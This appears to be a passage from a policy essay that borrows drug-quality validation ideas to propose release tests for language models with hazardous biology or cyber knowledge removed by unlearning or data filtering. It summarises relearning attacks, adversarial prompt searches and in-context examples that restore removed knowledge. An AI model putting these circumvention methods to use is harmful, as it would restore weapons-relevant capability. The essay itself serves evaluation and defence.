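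Both calculations assume that the test catches every failed removal. If a relearning test catches only half of them, 59 passes rule out a failure rate above 10%, not 5%. If the test cannot detect a certain way of hiding knowledge, no number of passes will help, because every run may hide the knowledge that way.

### Repeating the unlearning step

A developer cannot train a frontier model 59 times, but it could run the unlearning step 59 times from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained weights), changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the text. If one unlearning run takes a thousandth of the original training's computing (an invented but not outlandish figure), 59 runs would take about 6% of it and 299 runs about 30%. Relearning tests on every copy would take additional computing.

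Rerunning the knowledge-removal process to estimate its failure rate helps show how far to trust the shipped model's own test result. In drug manufacturing, process validation is used largely to provide assurance about tablets that nobody tested. The reruns aren't needed for that purpose here, because the developer can test the very model it means to ship.

Suppose a relearning test passes every model that has lost the knowledge, but also passes 5% of the models that still have it. If the unlearning step works in 90% of runs, a model that passes has about a 99% chance of having lost the knowledge. If the step works in only 1% of runs, that chance falls to about 17%, because most of the models that pass still have the knowledge. Sixty reruns would easily distinguish these cases, since about 54 would pass in the first and three or four in the second. If a developer reports only the model that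 passed, readers don't know what share of runs passed and can't tell how likely it is that the knowledge is gone.

Because reruns hold the checkpoint fixed, they still cannot vouch for another model. Let $\sigma_m$ be the spread in results between models and $\sigma_s$ the spread between seeds on one model. As a guide to how the method does on models in general, the average of $n$ reruns from one checkpoint has variance

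$$\sigma_m^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}.$$

More reruns shrink only the second term, which comes from variation between seeds. If recovery after an attack varies by 5 points between models and 2 points between seeds, the uncertainty falls from 5.4 points with one run to 5.0 with 59, and more runs would barely reduce it further.

The first term seems to be large. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method protected their larger models far better than their smaller ones. The recipe also matters, since the unlearned versions of a single Llama model in the TRIAGE experiment ranged from almost unchanged to badly damaged. Goel and colleagues' results are slightly more encouraging, because their ranking of unlearning methods held across model families. A developer might therefore learn from other models which method to prefer, but little about how much knowledge it will leave in their own model.

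None of these differences comes from the seed alone. A developer would have to measure the effect of the seed for its own procedure, which it can do directly with reruns. A wide spread between seeds would itself be a bad sign, since it would mean that the removal's success depended on the order in which the model happened to see the text.

Small models are the obvious surrogate for the rest, and the rule about representative material is worth borrowing here. Glarou and Jaggi's small model erred on the safe side, but another might not. A larger model may have learned the same fact in more ways, which could make the fact harder to remove.

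The European compromise for genetic disorders suggests a sensible way to divide the work. The developer could use small models to choose the settings and practise the relearning attacks, then do the unlearning runs that count on the flagship's own checkpoint. It could also practise on a checkpoint saved late in the flagship's training, which is the same size as the finished model, has nearly the same knowledge, and probably resembles it more closely than any small model does.

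### One patient and a million copies

Nearly all the concessions for cell therapies are justified by one of three problems: there is too little material, it will not keep, or a patient will suffer without it. None of these applies to a language model. Testers can ruin as many copies as they like, and the weights do not spoil during a two-week test. A developer can also keep a perfect copy of the model indefinitely, whereas a CAR-T factory may have to keep a photograph of a label instead of a sample. Only training runs are scarce, which justifies using surrogates and repeating the unlearning, but not shortening the test of the finished model.

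The harm from a failure is also distributed differently. If 5% of CAR-T batches are faulty and a company treats a hundred patients, about five will probably get a bad batch, and the company can investigate the first before it makes many more. If there is a 5% chance that an unlearned model still has the knowledge, either every copy has it or none does. The expected proportion of bad copies is also 5%, but the model's developer gets no early warning from a few isolated failures.

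This makes the out-of-specification rule hard to apply to language models. The rule works because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit, and a doctor advises on both. Most of the people a misused model might harm are not its users, and nobody has asked them to accept the risk. Only a very unusual emergency would make a model that failed its removal test necessary within days, and even then the developer could limit access to the few people who needed it.

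Release in stages is a better candidate, provided the stages follow what the developer can still undo. A provisional certificate could cover monitored access through the developer's own servers while testers finish the slower relearning attacks. A final certificate would cover publishing the weights. If an attack succeeded during the first stage, the developer could withdraw the model. After publication the developer would have no remedy, whereas a doctor who learns that an infused cell product was contaminated can still give the patient antibiotics.

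## Testing an unlearned language model for release

Provisional and final certificates would each need a specification. Models treated with the unlearning method RMU are a good subject for a first attempt at writing one, because many researchers have tested and attacked them.

### RMU and the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the questions that most researchers have used to test it. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, which cover biology, computer security and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, the writers asked about closely related knowledge, such as an earlier step or a single component. The published test has 3,668 questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores about 25%.

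RMU works on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. When the model reads hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations $h(t)$ for each token towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by a constant $c$. When the model reads ordinary text, RMU holds them near their original values $h_0(t)$. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2,$$

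where $\alpha$ sets how much the ordinary text counts. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the effect as flooding the model with "junk" whenever a hazardous topic comes up. After the researchers cleared the junk, the model mostly made sense again and regained much of its hazardous knowledge, though not all of it.

These are Li and colleagues' scores from 2024, in per cent, before and after RMU. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

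| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

A regulator in 2024 might have specified three limits: at most 35% on biology, at most 31% on cyber, and a loss of at most two points on MMLU. All three models would have passed. Researchers still work in much the same way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses WMDP to test for hazardous knowledge and RMU as a baseline.

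### Why no direct assay exists

The main concern with a model is how much it would help a real attacker. No equivalent of clinical trials links a model's WMDP score to that risk, and the score can be a poor guide to it for several reasons.

A model may fail a question in one format and answer it in another. It may also infer a removed fact from related ones, for example by estimating a bacterium's best growth temperature from those of its relatives. A model with a search tool can look the temperature up, and no change to the weights will prevent that. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further.

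Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. But they argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. That inference is fair for an unaltered model but not for one trained to score low.

The closest equivalent to a direct assay would be a trial in which some teams try to make a weapon with the model's help and others try without it. Nobody could let such a trial run to the end, so the testers would have to substitute harmless tasks and would again be measuring a proxy.

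Some evidence suggests that this proxy tracks more dangerous knowledge. While writing the test, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. They later tested Zephyr and Yi on these questions, and each model did about as well as it had on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The unlearning had therefore also affected knowledge more hazardous than the published questions covered. But the private questions were also multiple-choice, so they don't show how well a model's score predicts its ability to help an attacker.

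### The tests judged as drug assays

Before a laboratory can use an assay to release a drug, it has to validate the assay. The standard for this is ICH's *Q2(R2)*, whose first version dates from 1994. According to EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures* (2024), the current text has applied in the EU since 14 June 2024 and covers the procedures that companies use for release and stability testing. Four of the validation properties are especially useful for testing an unlearned model: specificity, accuracy, detection limit and robustness.

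An assay is specific if it responds only to the substance of interest. Question answering is a very unspecific test of knowledge removal. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. With Zephyr, this lowered the cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, compared with 28.2% for RMU, and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. The redirected model would therefore have met the cyber and MMLU limits of the 2024 specification, although nothing had been removed from it. Anyone with the model file could have restored the original by leaving out the redirection.

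Audits that look inside the model can also mislead. Some use soft tokens, lists of numbers that the auditor feeds to the model in place of words. Software adjusts the numbers until the model produces the supposedly forgotten text. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on TOFU's invented authors. A Llama-2 model that had learned about the authors needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to produce a target answer, and versions that had gone through unlearning needed between 3.06 and 3.40. A model that had never seen the authors needed only 3.07, so the low counts after unlearning are not evidence that the unlearning failed.

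Chen and colleagues then asked for strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. One soft token drew out 150 characters, and ten drew out more than 400. A random string of 150 characters from an alphabet of 94 contains about 1,000 bits of information. One soft token for these models consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, so the auditor's software has more than enough room to encode the string in the prompt itself. The audit would therefore reject every model, even one that contained none of the knowledge being tested for.

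Chemists guard against this kind of error by running a blank, a sample known not to contain the substance. The same precaution would help in interpreting *REBEL* (2026), which used automated search to find new prompts for unlearned models. On 100 WMDP biology questions, it recovered the right answer in 93% of cases from a model treated with one unlearning method and 85% from a model treated with another. A search that can keep trying may find some of these answers by chance, since ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right one 94% of the time. The results therefore need to be compared with those from the same search on a model that never had the knowledge.

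Accuracy means closeness to the true value. If a model knows a fraction $f$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $s = 0.25 + 0.75f$, which gives

$$f = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

On this reading, RMU cut Zephyr's knowledge of the biology answers from 52% to 8%. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that knew nothing would score 46% by always picking the longest answer, which the formula would convert to 28% knowledge. The score can also mislead after an attack. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found prompts that restored much of an RMU model's multiple-choice score, although its answers in conversation were often wrong and overconfident.

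A chemist would settle such doubts by testing reference samples of known strength, but there is no reference model with a known amount of hazardous knowledge. Planting facts in a model is at best a partial substitute.

The detection limit is the smallest amount that a test can reliably distinguish from zero. ICH gives the estimate $3.3\sigma/S$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of readings on a blank and $S$ is how steeply the reading rises with the amount present. For a model that only guesses on the 1,273 biology questions, $\sigma$ is about 1.2 percentage points. The score rises by 0.75 points for each additional 1% of the answers the model knows. The detection limit is therefore about 5% of the answers, or 68 questions.

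By this estimate, the test detected some remaining knowledge, or at least some skill at guessing, in Zephyr after RMU. But it could miss a model that still knew 60 of the answers, which might include every step of one procedure. A detection limit like this is acceptable in a tablet assay because milligrams of an impurity are roughly interchangeable.

A robust test gives the same result when its conditions change slightly. Li and colleagues used software to search for strings of characters that would make Yi-34B answer hazardous questions, one in biology and one in computer security. With the original model, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. With the RMU version, it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, which they took as a sign of resilience. Łucki and colleagues then modified the search and found text that raised the score of an RMU version of Zephyr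 on the biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. The models and questions differed, so this is not a direct replication, but it shows how much the verdict can depend on the tester's ingenuity.

### Relearning as a stability test

A tablet that passes its tests in the factory may decay on a hot shelf, so drug companies also run stability tests. EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* describes these tests as evidence of how quality changes over time under conditions such as temperature, humidity and light. *Convergence*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, lists the stress studies that companies run during development alongside the formal studies. ICH published the final version of the Q1 guideline on 26 November 2026, according to GMP-Verlag's *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*.

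A relearning test applies a similar stress to a model, using further training instead of heat. It simulates ordinary use as well as an attack, since companies that download open-weight models routinely fine-tune them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, note that even training on a harmless, unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning.

The early results were bad. In 2024 experiments, for example, Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. Their attacker made six passes through the training facts, tried six learning rates and kept the best result. Keeping the best result makes sense in a stress test, because a real attacker would do the same. They also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues published, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

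By 2026, some unlearned models resisted retraining much better. Xiao and colleagues, like Sondej and colleagues, think unlearning is shallow when it changes the few directions where a model's activations vary most, because retraining easily reverses those changes. Xiao and colleagues' method puts more of the change into the many directions where activations vary little. The table gives accuracy in per cent, for Zephyr in the first row and Llama-3.1-8B in the others.

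| Test and unlearning method | Original | Unlearned | After relearning | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | 64.4 | 29.9 | 62.4 | 5 examples |
| Biology, RMU (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 80% of the forget set |
| Cyber, RMU (Xiao and colleagues) | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 80% of the forget set |
| Cyber, best new variant (Xiao and colleagues) | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 80% of the forget set |

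The unlearned models in the last two rows differ by less than three points before the attack, so a regulator who relied on questions alone could hardly have told them apart. After the attack, they differ by 23 points.

Sondej and colleagues report the largest improvement. Their attacker trained the unlearned model for ten passes through hazardous text that did not overlap with the test, and they recorded the worst result at any point. They measured how far the model's probability for each token of the correct answer had fallen from the original model's level. Across 15 combinations of model and subject, the drop that remained after relearning was 4 to 40 times as large with their method as with the best of five rivals, with a median of 10 times.

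Those multiples need some care. Every method had to stay within the same strict limit on disturbing the model's ordinary predictions, and within that limit RMU hardly reduced Llama's knowledge of biology. Any ratio to such a small reduction will look impressive, so the absolute figures are more informative. On the biology test with Llama, the probability after unlearning was 0.017, and the attack raised it only to 0.033.

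Sondej and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by how well the resulting model withstood this same kind of attack. That is fair to the competing methods, but a drug regulator would want a stress test that the developer had not tuned against. They partly addressed this by testing an attacker who knew how their method worked, and who did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) also shows how much the relearning budget matters. Zephyr scored 26% on the biology questions after an unlearning method called NPO. Three passes of relearning raised its score to 51%, and in a test that varied the number of training examples, 60 examples raised it to 63%, about its original score. A version hardened against relearning reached only 36% with 60 examples. A "passes relearning" certificate would be nearly meaningless without the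 number of examples.

Companies can compress years of storage into months because heat mostly speeds up reactions that would happen anyway. Whether a short attack predicts a long one is less clear. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive that $T$ steps of relearning reverse about

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

of the change in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, where $c$ is a constant. Suppose a test runs until $c\sigma^2T = 3$ for a direction with a lot of variation. It will have reversed 95% of the change there, but only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. An attacker with a hundred times the budget would reach 95% there as well. Xiao and colleagues give a further argument that this would not happen, because the attacker's updates in such directions tend to cancel out. A regulator could check that with a few very long attacks, and ought to before trusting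 the short ones.

A relearning test also needs to record the model's general ability. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, one unlearning method damaged Zephyr so badly that it was close to guessing on general questions. The relearning attack raised its score on the target questions by 17 points, but it also raised its general score from 26% to 55%, which suggests that the training had largely repaired a broken model rather than restored the removed knowledge. That explanation does not apply to the RMU version of Zephyr, which regained 28 points. On three of the four models in the study, the methods with the best scores before the attack tended to regain the most after it, so a developer who picks a method by those scores alone may pick one of the easiest to reverse.

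### Where a limit could come from

A specification needs an acceptance limit as well as a test. Limits on a tablet's dose and impurities are based on evidence about patients. No comparable evidence connects a relearning score with harm, so a limit on that score would need another basis.

One possibility is to compare the unlearned model with a model that never had the knowledge. After the same relearning attack, let $A_u$ be the accuracy of the unlearned model, $A_o$ that of the original and $A_c$ that of the comparison model. The share of the knowledge that came back is then

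$$\frac{A_u - A_c}{A_o - A_c}.$$

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, $A_u/A_o$, is simpler, but it is not zero for a model that had nothing to recover. If we treat 57.6% in the cyber results above as the original model's score after the attack, and assume that the comparison model scores 28% (an invented figure), the simpler ratio gives the comparison model a recovery rate of 49%. With the correction, the RMU model regained 90% of the knowledge and the best new variant 12%. The RMU model fails on either measure, but only the corrected one could support a limit such as 10%.

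The test needs a comparison model, but training a second flagship model without the forget set would cost too much, and a smaller model trained on filtered data would differ in other ways. Deeb and Roger's design avoids this problem for isolated facts. If knowing some of the facts gives no clue to the others, a model without the knowledge should score close to guessing after the attack, so no comparison model is needed. To get near this condition, they had to remove WMDP questions that shared information with others or tested skills. They acknowledge that the approach does not work for skills such as programming, and much of the knowledge a virologist uses in the lab is probably of that kind.

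The limit also could not be much smaller than the test's uncertainty. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their accuracies at up to 5.5 points, so a rule that allowed accuracy up to 5 points above the comparison model's would need several times as many questions.

A different kind of limit would compare the training needed to restore the knowledge with the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it. This would supply the baseline that Deeb and Roger say relearning time lacks, because nobody can say whether 100 steps is fast or slow. If an attacker needs 200 documents to restore the knowledge and 2,000 to teach it afresh, restoring it takes a tenth as many documents, and a regulator could require the two numbers to be about equal.

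Equal costs would show that the removal had worked, but not that the model was safe to publish. The protein models trained without viral sequences were as free of viral knowledge as a model can be, but Maiwald and colleagues still retrained the largest for less than $80. A specification would therefore need to set a minimum amount of money and data for restoring the knowledge, as well as a ratio. That minimum should depend on what else an attacker could get. If another freely available model already has the knowledge, an attacker has no reason to spend $10,000 restoring it to this one.

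A limit set in dollars also weakens over time, as a medicine does. If the price of computing halved every two years, an attack that cost $10,000 in 2026 would cost about $300 in 2036. A drug company prints an expiry date on the pack, and patients throw away expired tablets. A developer could put an expiry date on the certificate for an open-weight model, but copies would stay in use after that date, so the original limit would have to be high enough for as long as they are used.

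### One specification for an interface, another for open weights

How strict these limits should be depends on who can do what to the model. Shankar and colleagues sort attackers by access, from those who can only send the model text up to those who hold its weights, and point out that most published evaluations assume text-only access. They conclude that the only adequate defence for hazardous knowledge is true forgetting, which leaves a model equivalent to one retrained without the data, and that no method they reviewed achieves it. Deeb and Roger suggest that safety may require only making the information hard enough to reach, although that difficulty is hard to measure.

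The stricter view seems right for models with open weights, and the less strict view for models that people can use only through the developer's interface. Li and colleagues meant RMU mainly for models behind an interface and said that it does not stop relearning in open models. Even the method that redirects activations could be a reasonable safeguard on a developer's own servers, where users cannot switch it off.

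Text alone can be enough to recover knowledge. Sondej and colleagues put five worked examples from the hazardous subject into the prompt and then asked biology questions. The original Llama model answered 52% correctly, the RMU version 29%, and their own version 0.1%. Guessing would get 25%, so their version was presumably no longer choosing among the four options. A tester should find out why before counting the score as a pass.

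The specification also needs a test for damage to knowledge that should remain. The MMLU averages in the 2024 results hid larger losses in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set and the ones defenders need. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how such damage spreads in a Llama model after gradient ascent, a simple and rather destructive unlearning method. They used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. It rose to 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on other text about the same topic and 2.4 times on unrelated topics. The amount of damage also varied across 100 forget sets, even though the algorithm and its settings stayed the same. Developers therefore have to measure the damage again for each subject they remove.

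A draft specification might look like this:

| Line | Model behind an interface | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions | Several formats, with a limit near the score of a model without the knowledge | The same, but only as a screening test |
| Attacks by text | Prompt searches and worked examples, each with a blank | The same |
| Relearning | Any training that the developer's own service allows customers to do | The strongest attacks testers can afford, with a stated budget and a blank |
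| Other knowledge | Separate limits for neighbouring subjects and for general ability | The same |
| Versions | The one on the servers | Common compressed versions as well |
| After release | New attacks as they appear, with power to withdraw the model | No remedy, so wider margins at the start |

The left-hand column is valid only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If somebody steals them, the model is in effect an open-weight model that has met only the weaker specification. A certificate for an interface would therefore also have to cover the security of the weights.

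### What an imperfect test can still do

None of these tests can show that knowledge is absent, so someone might conclude that a specification is pointless until better tests exist.

A test can be useful for rejecting models even if a pass proves little. The unlearning method RMU met the standard of 2024, but within months relearning tests showed that it had not removed the knowledge. If a model correctly answers questions about facts that its attacker never supplied, and that a model without the knowledge could not guess, then the knowledge was already in the weights. A better test would not overturn that result. A regulator who had required such a test for open-weight releases would have rejected the RMU models, with good evidence.

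This defence covers only tests that contaminated models fail more often than clean ones. The soft-token audit rejects both alike, so it cannot serve even as a crude filter. Running a test on a blank, a model that never learned the knowledge, shows whether the test also rejects clean models. This takes so little effort that no specification should accept a result without it.

Rejection also becomes less informative once developers know which attack to expect. They will tune their methods against it, as researchers already do, so more of the models that pass will happen to resist that particular attack. A regulator could keep some attacks private and change them from year to year.

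Testers could also measure how often the tests miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger built one model with knowledge deliberately hidden in it, and their attack found it. Testers could build fifty such models, each hiding its knowledge in a different way, mix them with clean models and count how many the specification catches. If it caught 45, a regulator would at least have a measured miss rate of one in ten for the ways of hiding knowledge already thought of.

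## Models trained on filtered data

Testers have to search an unlearned model for hidden knowledge because the model once had it. A developer who filters the training text tries to keep the model from ever learning that knowledge, much as a drug company controls the materials it buys. Process evidence should be strongest for filtered models, because a filter works on documents, which people can read, count and search.

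### From raw text to training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) describes a filter built to keep weapons-related biology out of a model, in enough detail to follow each step.

The first step was a keyword screen. A language model picked technical terms out of 15,231 papers on the target subject, and the researchers made a blocklist of the 6,178 terms that were reasonably specific to that subject. A simple program then searched every document for these terms and sent any document with fewer than two straight into the training text. The search took very little computing and cleared about 92% of the documents.

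A laboratory protocol and a news story about a vaccine can contain the same keywords, so the remaining documents go to a classifier. The researchers trained this classifier, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each document belongs to the target subject.

The developer then chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. One version of the filter used a threshold of 0.5. A more cautious version used 0.0105, so it removed a document unless the classifier was almost 99% sure it was harmless. The lower threshold raised the share of documents removed from 2% to 5% in the text for the last phase of training. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

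The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more blocklist terms, which was 8.42% of the main training text. With the classifier threshold set at 0.5, the filter dropped only 0.94%, so the classifier rated only about one in nine of the documents dropped by the strictest filter as probably on the target subject. A drug company couldn't afford to reject nine drums of powder to remove one bad one, but text is plentiful, and the models trained on the remaining text lost little general ability.

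### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and 10 million of them (one in a thousand) are hazardous. The filter's recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, determines how many remain in the training data.

| Recall | Hazardous documents left | Hazardous tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 1 billion |
| 98% | 200,000 | 200 million |
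| 99% | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 10 million |

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with 24,453 papers containing about 150 million tokens. A filter with 99% recall would leave about two-thirds as much hazardous text in the training data. However, that text would make up only one token in 100,000, and the model would normally read it only once.

How much a model learns from the documents a filter misses depends on repetition. If the filter misses 1% of documents at random, a fact that appears in only one document has a 99% chance of being removed. A fact that appears in 1,600 documents will remain in about 16, and 16 copies were enough for the larger *Hubble* model to learn details of an invented person's life. Filtering should therefore work best on obscure knowledge, which is mildly reassuring because widely repeated facts are the easiest for an attacker to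 find without a model. But filters don't miss documents at random. If every account of a technique uses a term that isn't on the blocklist, the filter can miss them all.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor would probably start with recall. O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of 98% for their blocklist, using a labelled test set. Most of the 10,800 target documents were scientific papers, or versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. About 1,000 came from the web, but the researchers had drawn these from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could hardly have missed any. Adding them raised the measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, as expected if the blocklist caught every one. The figure is therefore good evidence of recall on scientific papers but very weak evidence of recall on forum posts.

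Reading a random sample of the documents the filter let through has the same limitation as a sterility test, because a small sample will usually miss rare contamination. In the worked example with 99% recall, about one in 100,000 of those documents is hazardous, so an auditor would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

A second filter would help, if other people built it by a different method. Suppose it finds 5,000 documents in the raw text that experts confirm are hazardous, and the developer's filter had removed 4,900 of them. The developer's recall is then about

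$$\frac{4{,}900}{5{,}000} = 98\%.$$

The estimate will be too high if the two filters miss the same kinds of documents. Planted documents about an invented bacterium would help check for this.

The auditor's other main document would be the data manifest, a list with one row for each document in the raw text. A row might hold the document's hash, its source, the classifier's score, whether the document was kept, and the phase of training that used it. The auditor could check that the numbers of kept and dropped documents add up to the total, rerun the filter on some rows to confirm the scores, and look up papers that the filter should certainly have removed. The list has to cover every phase, because a developer who filters the main training text and then trains on a purchased set of unfiltered biology questions has undone some of the filtering. The auditor would also need proof that the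 shipped model was trained on the listed documents and no others.

Hardly any of this was possible when O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their training text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

### The same model with and without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the unfiltered text and some on filtered versions of it. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered text to reach that total. Because the models otherwise had the same design, comparing them comes close to showing what the missing documents contributed.

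The researchers used two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other never shows the options together and scores each possible answer separately, so the model cannot compare them. Random guessing scores about 25%.

| Training text | Biology, four options (%) | Biology, answers scored separately (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
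|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

Filtering reduced the models' accuracy to chance when they could not compare the answer options. When they could, their accuracy stayed about 10 points above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

The attack ran for 10,000 steps, or two passes through the 24,453 papers, and took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as models whose only safeguards were added after training. The researchers concede that an attacker who had got that far could easily run a few thousand more steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, as a harmless user might do, did not change the filtered models' biology scores. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit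 breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous text they were given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no model withstood an attack that combined supplied text with fine-tuning. An attacker who already has the right paper could read it without a model, but a model could help by explaining the paper and applying it.

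The team also tried to go beyond filtering by training models on deliberately false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions.

In a similar experiment published in August 2025, Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering lowered the score on harmful questions about a third of the way to the level of guessing, with no clear loss elsewhere. Most of the gap remained, so models described as trained on filtered data can differ widely in how much harmful knowledge they retain.

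In 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. The largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, as did Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method.

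### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has tried filtering on a model near the frontier. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

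*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. According to Moonshot's explanation, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. Moonshot traced this improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises.

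The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The score rose by nearly 48 points instead of 57. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked, and a real attacker can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard, two more attempts at each would raise the released model's score from 81% to about 94%, but the true gain would be smaller because some tasks are much harder than others.

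The measured effect may not be reliable. Constantin gives a fourth score from the same test, 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The four scores correspond to 7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks, or some multiple of 21, and the entire effect of the filtering may have been two exploits. Two equally capable models could easily differ by that much through luck. A regulator should ask for the number of tasks as well as the percentages, and preferably for results from more than one training run.

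Outside tests make the finished model's ability fairly clear. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes tested K3 on a different set of exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. By December the British institute had tested K3.1 Pro on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had represented the closed frontier in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

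Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it never claimed that the skill was absent. It said the best closed models were still ahead, and by its own count DeepSeek's open model also scored higher. The company could therefore have followed its procedure exactly, met its goal and still published a very capable hacking model. A certificate that recorded only the procedure would be accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for an assurance of safety.

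### Why the skill survived

The skill could have survived for several reasons. The filter may have missed some security material, and Baptista and Maier give no figure for its recall. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that it was built by further training an existing model. K3.1 Pro therefore presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned about security, and filtering later training data could not remove it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were trained from scratch.

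The third possibility is that the model rebuilt the skill from knowledge that Moonshot meant it to keep. In one classic flaw, a program copies a user's text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the text's length. Repairing this flaw requires recognising it and understanding that long text will overwrite the adjacent memory. Exploiting it requires the same understanding and a lot of debugging, which is also an ordinary programming skill. Deleting every document that mentions hacking could still leave nearly all of this knowledge in the training data.

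K3's low score makes the third explanation fairly plausible. If inherited knowledge were enough, K3 should have scored higher than 33%. Moonshot had removed the security material from the training that raised the score to 81%, so general practice at coding and long tasks probably caused much of the improvement. That practice may have taught the model new skills or only taught it to use what K3 already knew, and Moonshot's comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

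Drug makers have faced the same problem. In the sartan case, nitrosamines could form during manufacture from permitted chemicals, so testing each delivery for nitrosamines would not have kept them out of the tablets. Chemists could work out afterwards which chemicals had reacted, but nobody can yet list the permitted subjects that combine to give a model a particular skill.

### Biology facts and hacking skill

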